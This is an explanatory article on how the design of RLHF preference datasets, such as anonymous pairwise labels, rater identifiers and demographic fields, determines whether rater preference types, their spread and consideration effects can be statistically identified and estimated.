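# How the design of a preference dataset determines which preference types and consideration effects can be estimated

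## Preference types, consideration sets and what a preference record contains

Companies that build AI chatbots collect preference datasets, which record people's comparisons of several responses to the same prompt. Most of these judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank a chatbot's responses. Second, developers combine the judgements where several people judged the same response. Third, they use the results to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a numerical score. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot until its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

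The people who rate responses differ in what they want from a response and in what they notice in it. Before collecting any judgements, the dataset's designers decide what to ask raters and which details of their answers to save. These decisions largely determine whether a statistician can later recover either difference.

### The anatomy of a record

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical dataset as a set of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking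 a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer.

A triplet leaves out much of the information about a judgement. In a made-up example, a grieving user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a prompt that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses to show how values divide people. Response A offers comfort through faith, response B offers secular comfort, and response C is a polite sentence with little content. Here is a bare record of one judgement beside a fuller one from the same rater.

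| Field | Bare record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I'm struggling with a loss" | the same |
| Menu (the responses on the screen) | A and B | A, B and C |
| Display order | missing | B, C, A |
| Answer | A over B | A first, then C, then B |
| Tie or "neither" button | not on offer | on offer, not pressed |
| Rater identifier | missing | rater 0412 |
| Response time | missing | 48 seconds |

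Published datasets vary in how much of the right-hand column they contain. For *DesignPref* (2025), 20 professional designers compared 600 pairs of interface designs and marked the strength of each preference on a four-point scale. Every label has a persistent identifier for the designer, which can be just a number as long as it is the same across all of that person's judgements. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of prompt and responses have judgements from at least ten people each, and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

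Ties are easily dropped from preference data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and set aside the 31% that were ties before fitting a standard model that does not allow for them. Response times also tend to be missing, although platforms typically log them. The paper also examined a visual task in which the experimenter controlled the size of the gap between the two options. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest, so response time gave information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. It is less certain that this holds for reading chatbot answers, because they also differ in length and difficulty.

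### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model links such records to scores. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. If exp(r(A)) is four times exp(r(B)), which means a reward difference of 1.39, A wins 80% of the time. The model goes back to Zermelo in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so statisticians pin the scale down by convention, for instance by setting one reward to zero. In RLHF, r is usually a neural network that takes in the prompt and the response, which lets it score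 responses that no rater has ever seen.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The rater picks a favourite from the menu, then a favourite from what remains, and so on down:

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))].

When the rater names only a favourite, the formula reduces to its first factor. The model implies that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on the menu, a strong property called Luce's choice axiom. This is often unrealistic, because adding a near-copy of A to the menu should take more votes from A than from B.

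### Raters who want different things

A latent preference type is a group of raters who share one reward function, when nothing in the record marks who belongs to the group. In a mixture model each rater belongs to one of k types, and type h has its own reward function r_h and its own share w_h of the population:

P(A ≻ B) = w_1 σ(r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + w_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

Suppose that half the raters in the grief example are religious and half are secular. For religious raters, exp(r) is 4 for A and 1 for both B and C. For secular raters, it is 4 for B and 1 for both A and C. Religious raters choose A over B 80% of the time, and secular raters do so 20% of the time. In the pooled data, A and B each win half of the comparisons between them, and each beats C in 65% of comparisons.

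*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot, in general, reproduce a mixture of several. The grief example is an exception because it is symmetrical. A reward function that scores A and B equally, and both 0.62 above C, matches all three pooled percentages exactly. A developer therefore cannot rely on a poor fit to detect the mixture.

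Discrete types are a simplification, and preferences can also be modelled as varying continuously across raters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) covers both approaches. In the continuous version, which econometricians call the random coefficient logit, every response has known scores ψ on features such as relevance, informativeness and style. Each rater has a weight vector β over those features, and the reward is the weighted sum β·ψ. The population is a distribution f over weight vectors, and choice probabilities are averages over f.

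A mixture of k types is the special case in which f is concentrated on k points. With one feature for religious comfort and one for secular comfort, the two groups in the grief example have weights (1.39, 0) and (0, 1.39), and a smooth f would add people who like some of each. However, somebody has to choose the features in advance. Estimating f, the spread of weights in the population, is also a separate problem from estimating a particular person's weight vector, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer from a handful of that person's comparisons.

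### Raters who notice different things

Marketing researchers studied limited noticing long before chatbots existed. A shopper who faces hundreds of products compares only a few of them, and in 1977 Wright and Barbour named those few the consideration set. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, illustrate it with someone booking a hotel, who filters five hundred offers by guest rating, price and star class until three remain, and then picks the best of the three. Choice on this account has two stages, first noticing and then preferring. If λ(S) is the probability that a rater considers exactly the subset S of the menu, then

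P(rater chooses A) = Σ λ(S) × exp(r(A)) / [sum of exp(r) over the responses in S],

where the outer sum runs over every S that contains A.

A religious rater who reads all three grief responses chooses A two times in three. If A is at the bottom of the page and one time in four the rater doesn't scroll that far and chooses between B and C, A's share falls to one half, and B and C get a quarter each. Plackett–Luce gives the same shares for a rater whose exp(r(A)) is 2. An analyst who assumed full reading would therefore estimate A's reward as 0.69, half its true value, even though the rater's preferences had not changed.

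Experiments suggest that people sometimes choose without considering every option. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) had 2,135 people make choices online, and people had to solve a small cognitive task to understand the options. They estimate that with the hardest version of the task, about 24% of people may have chosen something worse than their favourite because they had not considered everything. With the easiest version, it was under 4%. The data were consistent with a model in which preferences stayed fixed and only consideration varied. These were paid choices in an economics experiment, so the percentages should not be applied to raters of AI responses, but raters may also miss things because reading two long answers closely takes effort.

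With only two responses on the screen, most raters will presumably look at both. They are more likely to miss a feature of a response, such as a wrong dosage in the fourth paragraph, so a consideration set can contain features as well as whole responses. Xing models the milder form of this inattention with an attention multiplier, a factor on the reward difference that shrinks its effect on the choice. When the multiplier is zero, the difference has no effect. The model also has a separate term for display order and other default tendencies.

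### What a single fitted reward can hide

Standard RLHF fits one reward function to all raters' labels. Suppose again that A and B split the votes evenly. The raters may find the two replies equally good, or half may be religious and half secular, with each group preferring a different reply. Or B may include a helpline number that no longer works, and every rater would have chosen A four times in five had they noticed. A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal rewards in all three cases. Training on those rewards is harmless if the raters are indifferent. If they are divided, the chatbot learns no reason to prefer either reply, whoever is asking. If they missed the dead number, training does not discourage the chatbot from giving out such numbers.

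*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. One of its main examples is the rater's identity. In a hypothetical case, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

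Shirali and colleagues also prove that when the compared pairs are a uniform random sample, the single fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset, even with unlimited data. They construct a case with two equally large types in which raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order that DPO learns for the other two.

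For missed features, Xing distinguishes two kinds of difficult comparison. A comparison is "hard because close" when the responses are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when they differ a lot but the difference takes effort to see. Xing argues that subtle misalignment is the hidden kind, which seems right because a hurried rater will mark a fluent but misleading answer as fine.

A divided population is not always a problem for the developer. Coyne argues that when raters stand in for the developer's own judgement, their disagreement can often count as noise. When they represent the public, the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to measure. But both approaches require telling a real division in preferences from disagreement that arises because some raters missed a difference between the responses.

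### Identifiable, generically identifiable, estimable

A parameter is identifiable when each of its values produces a different distribution of data, so that unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this test to rewards by requiring that an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences contain enough information to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

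A coin lands heads with unknown probability p. Anyone who watches enough tosses can learn p. But suppose we only hear about the coin from a lookout who sees each toss with unknown probability a, calls out "heads" when he sees heads, and otherwise stays silent. We then hear calls at a rate of a × p per toss. A rate of 0.3 fits a lookout who sees every toss of a coin with p = 0.3, but it fits a lookout who misses half the tosses of a coin with p = 0.6 just as well. More tosses would not help, because p is not identifiable from these calls.

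If the lookout also calls out "tails" and "missed it", a and p can be determined separately. The share of missed tosses gives a, and the share of heads among the rest gives p. The exception is when a is exactly zero, because the lookout then misses every toss and the calls carry no information about p. In the square of possible values of a and p, these cases form a single edge, which has no area. The pair is therefore generically identifiable, meaning identifiable except on a set of parameter values with zero volume.

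A parameter is estimable if it is identifiable and can also be recovered with useful precision from a dataset of realistic size. If the lookout is alert and the coin is roughly fair, 1,000 tosses are enough to estimate p to within about 3 percentage points. If the lookout sees only one toss in a hundred, those tosses yield about ten sightings, and the margin grows to about 30 points.

Applying the test to preference models requires two small allowances. Rewards count as identified if they are known up to an arbitrary constant, and types count as identified even if the labels "type 1" and "type 2" could be swapped. Even with these allowances, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one anonymous two-way judgement per rater does not identify the distribution of preferences, however many raters take part. The lookout's case suggests where to look for a remedy, because changing the permitted answers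 made p recoverable without extra tosses. The designer of a preference dataset can choose which fields to save and which questions to put to raters. The designer needs to know which of these choices make types, weight distributions or consideration effects identifiable, and how many judgements are then needed to estimate them.

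## What one anonymous pairwise label per person can reveal

Preference datasets typically omit rater identifiers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, point out that this leaves about one bit of information per person. Even if a rater compared hundreds of pairs, an analyst who cannot link the judgements must treat each as a different person's only answer.

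### Two populations with the same win rates

A user asks a chatbot for an opinion on her short story. Response X is blunt, Y is in between, and Z is gentle. Suppose only bluntness matters, and it is 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z. A rater's reward for a response is the rater's weight on bluntness times the response's bluntness.

In the split population, half the raters have a weight of +2, so their rewards for X, Y and Z are 2, 0 and −2. The other half have a weight of −2 and the opposite rewards. In the indifferent population, every rater has a weight of 0. The Bradley–Terry model gives these win rates:

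| Pair | Raters with weight +2 | Raters with weight −2 | Split population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Y over Z | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| X over Z | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns match for a general reason. The logistic function satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so for any weight vector β and any pair of responses whose features differ by Δ,

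½ σ(β·Δ) + ½ σ(−β·Δ) = ½.

Chidambaram and colleagues use this identity to prove the result from the previous section, that two-way choices do not identify the distribution of weights. A million comparisons would only confirm that each win rate is close to 50%. Comparing new responses does not help either, because the identity holds for every possible pair. Asking each rater to pick a favourite from three responses removes the ambiguity, under fairly mild conditions.

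The difference between the populations matters because, if the developer knew that the raters were split, it could offer a blunt mode and a gentle mode, and every rater would get a reward of 2 instead of the 0 that Y provides. In the indifferent population, adding a second mode would have no benefit.

The problem also arises when pairs don't split evenly. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of 1 and 40% are indifferent, so that X beats Y in 64% of comparisons and beats Z in 73%. Replacing the indifferent raters with equal numbers of raters with weights of +2 and −2 leaves both percentages exactly the same.

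Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated the problem with three artificial personality types that had different tastes in short self-descriptions. The second type's tastes were the exact opposite of the first's. Each simulated rater judged one pair. An algorithm then sorted the raters into hidden types and trained a separate language model for each. On the two opposed types, the best of these models reached accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0%, barely better than guessing, while models trained on plenty of data with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The gap was smaller on the third type, which had no opposite. There the algorithm's best model reached 65.1%, compared with 71.0% when the true types were known.

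### The average and the spread of rewards

A developer that plans to train one chatbot for everybody may not need to know the preference types, only which response has the highest average reward across raters. But one anonymous pairwise label per person isn't always enough to determine that either.

Suppose X and Y are the only responses, and 60% of raters have a weight of about +1.6 while 40% have a weight of −6. Raters in the larger group choose X 83% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so X wins half the comparisons overall. But the average weight is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.44, so Y has the higher average reward. If we flip the sign of every weight, X still wins half the comparisons but has the higher average reward.

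The problem arises because the logistic function is curved. A rater with a reward difference of 6 has nearly four times as much at stake as a rater with a difference of 1.6, but the probability of choosing the better response rises only from 83% to almost 100%. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same obstacle arises for any nonlinear link between reward differences and choice probabilities.

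Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward is not learnable without information about the raters if there are at least two responses and two types, and choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards. To count as learning the ranking, an algorithm only has to get it right slightly more often than chance, but it must do so for every possible set of rewards. The amount of data it needs may depend on the average rewards but not on how the types differ.

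Their second impossibility result concerns the spread of opinion, measured by V, the variance across raters of the reward difference between two responses. For X and Y, V is 4 in the split population and 0 in the indifferent one. An M-estimator fits a model by minimising a loss averaged over the data points, as maximum likelihood and most ordinary machine learning methods do. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate V consistently from anonymous judgements, meaning with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. In the running example, no other kind of method would work either, because the two populations have different values of V but produce identically distributed data.

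They wanted to know V so that they could correct DPO for disagreement among raters. If m is the average reward difference between A and B, then approximately

P(A ≻ B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate down towards 50%. A win rate of 70% could come from raters who all see the same modest difference, or from raters who disagree widely around a larger one. Each pair of responses supplies one equation with two unknowns, although two judgements from the same rater are enough to estimate V.

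The spread also matters to a developer that cares about inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would favour the first.

A method that cannot identify the best response can still avoid choosing a terrible one. Halpern and colleagues survey worst-case bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, with Bradley–Terry raters who choose more decisively as a parameter η increases. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, for every method there is some population in which the best achievable average reward is at least about η/2 times what the method obtains. For standard reward learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the worst-case factor is at least about η. The guarantee is weakest when raters are decisive, because a rater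 who always picks the better response gives no hint of how much better it is.

### What the fitted reward tracks instead

A reward model trained on anonymous pairs still produces a ranking of the responses by their average win rate, also called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the idealised case in which the win rates are known and each response can have any score. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, an equality already in Zermelo's work. The predicted rate increases with the response's score, so responses with higher actual rates must have higher scores.

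In the lopsided population, this ranking can be the reverse of the one a developer would want. X and Y each win half of their comparisons, as do Y and Z. But X beats Z 58% of the time, because the larger group becomes surer of its choice when the gap in bluntness doubles, while the smaller group was already almost certain. The fitted reward therefore ranks X first and Z last, the reverse of their order by average reward.

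Now suppose the developer had shown the same raters, with the same weights, three different responses with bluntness values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The logistic function is nearly straight over such small differences, so raters with strong feelings have more influence on the win rates. The bluntest response loses to the middle one 53% of the time and to the gentlest one 56% of the time, and the fitted reward ranks the gentlest first.

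Shirali and colleagues examined how often this happens with realistic opinions. For 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated rewards for the answer options in different groups of respondents and calculated Borda counts. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The rate for chatbot responses could be quite different, since these were survey answers with rewards inferred from a model. One reason to expect unstable rankings of chatbot responses is that a chatbot can generate many paraphrases of a single answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe how adding near-copies to a dataset can change the rewards of the other responses.

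### Identifying the average rater

Ge and colleagues nevertheless prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average reward. They make stronger assumptions than Shirali and colleagues, who let each type have any rewards. Ge and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that every rater's weight vector θ has length one. They also assume that, for any direction q in the space of features, the developer can find a prompt and two responses whose features differ in that direction.

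With bluntness and length as the two axes of a compass, one rater's weight vector might point due north. The developer asks this rater about directions chosen at random. If the rater always picks the response with the higher reward, they accept every direction in the northern half and reject the rest. The accepted directions lean east as often as west, so their average points due north.

The same symmetry argument works for any weight vector θ and any number of features d. If we count each accepted direction q as q and each rejected direction as zero, the average over all directions is c × θ, where c is 1/π for two features and at least 1/√(2πd) in general.

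It does not matter that nobody answers more than one question, because averaging over questions and then over raters gives the same result as averaging over both at once. The developer asks each of T raters about one random direction and computes

average weight vector ≈ (sum of the accepted directions) / (c × T).

Multiplying this vector by a response's features gives the response's average reward. To keep the error below ε, the developer needs on the order of d/ε² raters, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features and an error of 0.1, that is 100,000 people, up to a constant factor. The method also works if raters answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, although the noise in their answers weakens the signal.

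The weakest point is probably the assumption that all weight vectors have length one, which means that everybody cares equally strongly. In the lopsided population, X beats Z 60% of the time if raters always choose the response they prefer. Rescaling the weights to +1 and −1 gives an average of +0.2, which makes X the best response, whereas Z was best under the original weights. A developer may have good reasons to count everybody equally, but that is a decision about fairness and cannot be derived from these data.

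Comparisons in every direction are also a demanding requirement. For example, it might be hard to write two responses that differ in bluntness but not in length, accuracy or tone. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They present their positive results as a theoretical upper limit and leave developers the engineering problem of generating suitable pairs.

Even with this much structure, the labels do not identify the spread of opinion. Ge and colleagues consider a population in which half the weight vectors are close to θ and half close to −θ. Every win rate is then 50%, whichever way θ points. The raters might disagree about bluntness or about length, and a developer that wanted to avoid the contentious feature could not tell from the win rates which one it was.

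More generally, a rater at θ and a rater at −θ give opposite answers to every question, so together they add one vote to each side, whatever θ is. Single comparisons therefore reveal only imbalances between opposite directions. They identify the odd moments of the weight distribution, such as the mean and the third moment, but not the even ones, such as the second moment, which is needed to calculate the variance. A second comparison from each rater makes it possible to identify the even moments too.

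### Two types and five responses

Assuming that there are only two types helps a great deal, at least in principle. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled a long-standing question about mixtures of two Bradley–Terry models. They assume that the analyst knows the exact win rate for every pair among n responses but has no information about who gave which judgement. The unknowns are the value of exp(r) for each response in each type, and the population share of the first type. Fixing one response's value at 1 in both types leaves 2n − 1 unknowns.

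The theorem shows that, with at least five responses, the equations have exactly two solutions for all positive values of exp(r) and all shares strictly between 0 and 1, except on a set with zero volume. One solution is the true mixture, and the other is the same mixture with the labels "type 1" and "type 2" swapped, so the mixture is generically identifiable.

Four responses are too few because their six pairs provide only six equations for seven unknowns. Five responses provide ten equations for nine unknowns, but having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof needed algebraic geometry. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the win rates as polynomial equations. Under certain technical conditions, such a system has the same number of solutions for almost every value of its coefficients, so checking one well-chosen case is enough. They checked a case with five responses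 using computer algebra software and extended the result to larger numbers of responses by induction.

They also give a family of exceptions in which the two types have equal shares. For one response, exp(r) is t for the first type and 1/t for the second. For another response, these values are swapped, and for every other response exp(r) is 1 for both types. Every pair then splits 50–50 for any positive t, however many responses there are. The split population is the case t = e² (about 7.4), and the indifferent population is the case t = 1.

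### How both kinds of result can be true

Two populations with the same win rates, such as the split and indifferent ones, are enough to rule out identifiability, and the lemma by Chidambaram and colleagues needed only one such pair. Generic identifiability, however, allows counterexamples as long as they have zero volume in the parameter space. The split population requires exactly equal shares and exactly opposite rewards. If the shares and rewards of two types were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of getting such a case would be zero.

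The impossibility result for average rewards still holds, for a related reason. The definition of learnability allows no exceptions, and it requires a single sample size to work for all populations with the same average rewards, however close some of them are to an exception.

Being close to an exception is a serious problem in practice. Suppose 51% of raters have a weight of +2 and 49% have a weight of −2. X beats Y in 50.8% of comparisons and Z in 51.0%. If everyone instead had a weight of 0.03, X would again beat Y in 50.8% of comparisons but would beat Z in 51.5%. The data would distinguish a population split between strong opposing preferences from a nearly indifferent one only by a half-point difference in X's win rate against Z.

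The table shows roughly how many comparisons are needed for the evidence of a split to reach two standard errors. Each comparison comes from a different rater, and the three pairs appear equally often.

| Share with weight +2 / share with weight −2 | Comparisons needed to detect the split |
|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | about 3,000 |
| 51% / 49% | about 290,000 |
| 50.1% / 49.9% | about 29 million |
| 50% / 50% | no number is enough |

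Win rates change smoothly as the shares change, so populations near an exception have nearly the same win rates as the exception. If the imbalance is ten times smaller, the signal is ten times smaller and the required sample is a hundred times larger. These figures are optimistic because they are for detecting that a split exists in a model with a single known feature. Estimating each type's rewards would take more data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave sample size aside, so their theorem shows that two-type mixtures are almost always identifiable, but not that they can be estimated in practice.

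Whether exceptions are rare also depends on which populations the analyst considers. The theorem assumes exactly two types. In the earlier example, a population with two types (weights of 1 and 0) had the same win rates as one with three (weights of 1, +2 and −2), so an analyst who is unsure of the number of types could not tell them apart. The theorem also assumes that each response can have its own reward. If rewards instead depend on a few features, as in the running example, the possible populations occupy zero volume in the space that the theorem covers. The exceptions also have zero volume, so the theorem alone does not rule out that all of these populations are exceptions.

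When raters' weights vary continuously, anonymous pairwise labels usually cannot show how many raters disagree and how many are indifferent. For example, if weights follow a bell curve centred on +1 that extends below zero, some raters have weights near +0.5 and others near −0.5. Replacing equal numbers of raters with exactly opposite weights with indifferent raters would leave every win rate unchanged. The same substitution works for any smooth distribution with raters on both sides of zero.

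## Recording which rater gave each judgement

A rater identifier lets an analyst count combinations of answers, such as how often a rater who chose the blunt response on one occasion chose it again on another. Judgements known to come from the same rater are called linked judgements, and the probability of a combination of answers is called a joint probability. The identifier does not change the win rates, which count each judgement separately.

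### Two answers from the same rater

In the short-story example, suppose each rater compares the blunt response X with the in-between response Y on two occasions, and the two answers are independent given the rater's preferences. In the split population, raters with a weight of +2 choose X with probability 0.881, so they choose it both times with probability 0.881² ≈ 0.776. Raters with a weight of −2 do so with probability 0.119² ≈ 0.014. The average across the population is 0.395. In the indifferent population, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every rater.

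| One rater's two answers | Split population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| X both times | 39.5% | 25% |
| X, then Y | 10.5% | 25% |
| Y, then X | 10.5% | 25% |
| Y both times | 39.5% | 25% |

X wins half the comparisons in both populations, but raters in the split population give the same answer twice 79% of the time, compared with 50% in the indifferent one. About a dozen raters, each answering twice, are enough for this difference to reach two standard errors. Anonymous comparisons could not reveal it, however many were collected. When the split was 51% to 49%, the anonymous design needed about 290,000 comparisons, but a dozen raters with two linked answers each would still be enough, because a rater's consistency does not depend on how many others share her taste. Weaker disagreement requires more raters, about 1,100 when the weights are +0.5 and −0.5.

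A real rater who sees the same two responses again will probably remember her first answer. The designer can avoid this by asking about Y versus Z the second time, since that pair has the same gap in bluntness. The table then gives the probabilities of choosing the blunter or the gentler response each time, if raters care about the two gaps equally.

Raters can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with taste. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability parameter β, so that

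P(A ≻ B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose half the raters choose X 88% of the time and the other half answer at random. X then wins 69% of comparisons, and a rater asked twice chooses X both times with probability 51%, compared with 48% if every rater had the same 69% chance of choosing X. Recording which rater gave each answer therefore shows that raters differ, but not whether the second half are indifferent or careless. Answers depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, so distinguishing indifference from carelessness requires a further assumption, such as a reward function that all raters share.

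### Estimating the spread of rewards

Shirali and colleagues use linked judgements to estimate V, the variance of the reward difference, which they need for their correction to DPO. They train a model, J, on pairs of judgements from the same rater to predict the joint probability of the rater's two choices. Because J is trained on many different pairs of comparisons, it can estimate this probability for two identical comparisons even if no rater ever answered the same question twice.

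For X and Y, the analyst gets two probabilities from this model. J₁ is the probability of choosing X both times, which is 0.395 in the split population, and J₂ is the probability of choosing X and then Y, which is 0.105. Their sum is X's ordinary win rate of 0.5, because a rater who chose X the first time must choose X or Y the second time.

J₁ is also the average, across raters, of the squared probability of choosing X. Subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance across raters, 0.395 − 0.5² = 0.145. The variance would be zero if every rater had the same probability of choosing X.

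The last step converts a variance of probabilities into a variance of rewards. Let m be the average reward difference and σ′(m) the slope of the logistic function at that point. Near m, a small change in the reward difference changes the choice probability by about σ′(m) times as much, so the variance changes by the square of that factor:

V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)².

In the split population, m is 0 and the slope is 1/4, so the estimate is 0.145 / 0.0625 ≈ 2.3, while the true variance is 4.

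The estimate is too low because the logistic function flattens out away from the centre. On a straight line with a slope of 1/4, a rater with a reward difference of 2 would choose X 100% of the time, but the real figure is 88%. The method therefore underestimates strong preferences. It works well for mild disagreement, giving 0.24 for weights of +0.5 and −0.5, where the true value is 0.25. It works poorly for the deep divisions that a developer would most want to know about, giving 3.7 for weights of +4 and −4, where the true value is 16. When m is 0, the estimate can never exceed 4, since the variance of a probability is at most 1/4.

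A better formula could not fully solve this, because answers about X and Y alone do not determine V. Suppose 59% of raters have weights of +6 or −6, in equal numbers, and 41% are indifferent. Two answers about X and Y from the same rater then have the same joint probabilities as in the split population, but V is about 21. Asking about a different pair as well would help, because the probability that a rater chooses X over Y and also X over Z is 0.434 in the split population and 0.396 in this one.

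Two answers from each rater about one pair are also not always enough to determine which response has the higher average reward. Y has the higher average in the lopsided population from the previous section, but X does if the sign of every weight is flipped. In both cases, X wins half the time and a rater chooses X both times with probability 0.415.

The formula also requires m, which nobody observes. Shirali and colleagues estimate it from the chatbot's own probabilities during training, which in DPO imply a reward for each response. They tested the resulting correction in a small simulation with 40 possible prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of rater. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, although the responses with the highest average reward were the favourites of the two outer types. The corrected version favoured those responses. Strengthening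 the correction beyond the theoretically recommended level brought the results even closer to the best policy, possibly because the estimator understates strong disagreement. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it is unclear how well the correction would work with people.

### Two comparisons and the whole distribution

Varying the questions makes linked answers much more informative. Suppose raters care about bluntness and length, and consider two populations. In one, half the raters want blunt responses, half want gentle ones, and nobody cares about length. In the other, half want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about bluntness. The developer asks each rater two questions:

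- long and blunt, or short and gentle?
- short and blunt, or long and gentle?

Each question splits 50–50 in both populations. But raters who care about bluntness tend to choose two blunt responses or two gentle ones, while raters who care about length tend to choose one of each. The developer can therefore tell which feature is contentious.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weight vectors. Their estimate of the average weight vector adds up the directions that raters accept. For the second moment, which gives the variance, the developer asks each of T raters about two random directions, q₁ and q₂, and computes

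average of θθᵀ ≈ (sum of q₁q₂ᵀ over raters who accept both directions) / (c² × T),

where θ is a rater's weight vector and c is the same constant as before. Raters with opposite weight vectors do not cancel each other out here, because θθᵀ is the same for θ and −θ.

The proof for the remaining moments extends this idea. Let b be a rater's weight on bluntness. Single comparisons identify the averages of odd powers such as b and b³, and any even power is the product of two odd ones, for example b⁴ = b³ × b. The analyst makes a noisy estimate of b³ from a rater's first answer and of b from her second. The two questions are independent random draws, so for each rater the product of the estimates equals b⁴ on average, and its mean across raters is the mean of b⁴.

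Both answers must come from the same rater, because multiplying answers from two different raters would give the mean of b³ times the mean of b, which is zero in both populations above. The same method works for products of different weights. All the moments together determine the distribution, because vectors of length one lie in a bounded region.

The theorem relies on the same strong assumptions that Ge and colleagues used for the average rater, including weight vectors of length one and a suitable pair of responses for every direction. It also requires the developer to draw the questions at random, regardless of who is answering. The theorem extends to raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a rater's two answers are independent once her weights are fixed. It does not cover the indifferent population, because an indifferent rater has a weight vector of length zero, but linked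 answers do distinguish that population from the split one.

The second moment is estimable as well as identifiable. With d features, the developer needs on the order of d/ε² raters, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to keep its error below ε. Estimating the average takes about as many. With both estimates, the developer can choose a response by its average reward minus a penalty for the standard deviation across raters, but halving the error bound for this combined score takes sixteen times as many raters.

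Estimating higher moments seems to require far more raters. The upper bound on the number of raters for the k-th moment grows with (d + 1) to the power 3k + 2, which is hundreds of trillions for the fourth moment with ten features. The true requirement may be much lower, and asking each rater more questions reduces the bound, but the theorem alone doesn't justify expecting a detailed description of preferences from two answers per rater.

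### What demographic fields add

Demographic fields such as age or occupation describe the rater, which a bare identifier does not, but they can't replace the identifier. Suppose half the raters in the split population are professional writers and half are hobbyists, and 70% of the professionals but only 30% of the hobbyists have a weight of +2.

If the dataset records occupation without an identifier, the analyst sees that X beats Y 65% of the time among professionals and 35% of the time among hobbyists. These figures show that the groups differ, but they would also fit a population in which every professional has a mild weight of +0.63 and every hobbyist a weight of −0.63. With identifiers, the analyst would find that a professional who judges the pair twice chooses X both times with probability 55%. If all professionals shared the same mild preference, that probability would be 43%, so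 the professionals must disagree with each other.

Demographic fields let a model relate preferences to raters' characteristics, and so predict the preferences of someone who has not yet judged anything, which an identifier cannot help to do. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which the reward is vᵀΘφ, where v contains information about the rater, φ contains the features of the response, and Θ is a learned matrix. Demographic fields also let researchers check whether the raters resemble the population they are supposed to represent, and reweight the answers if they do not.

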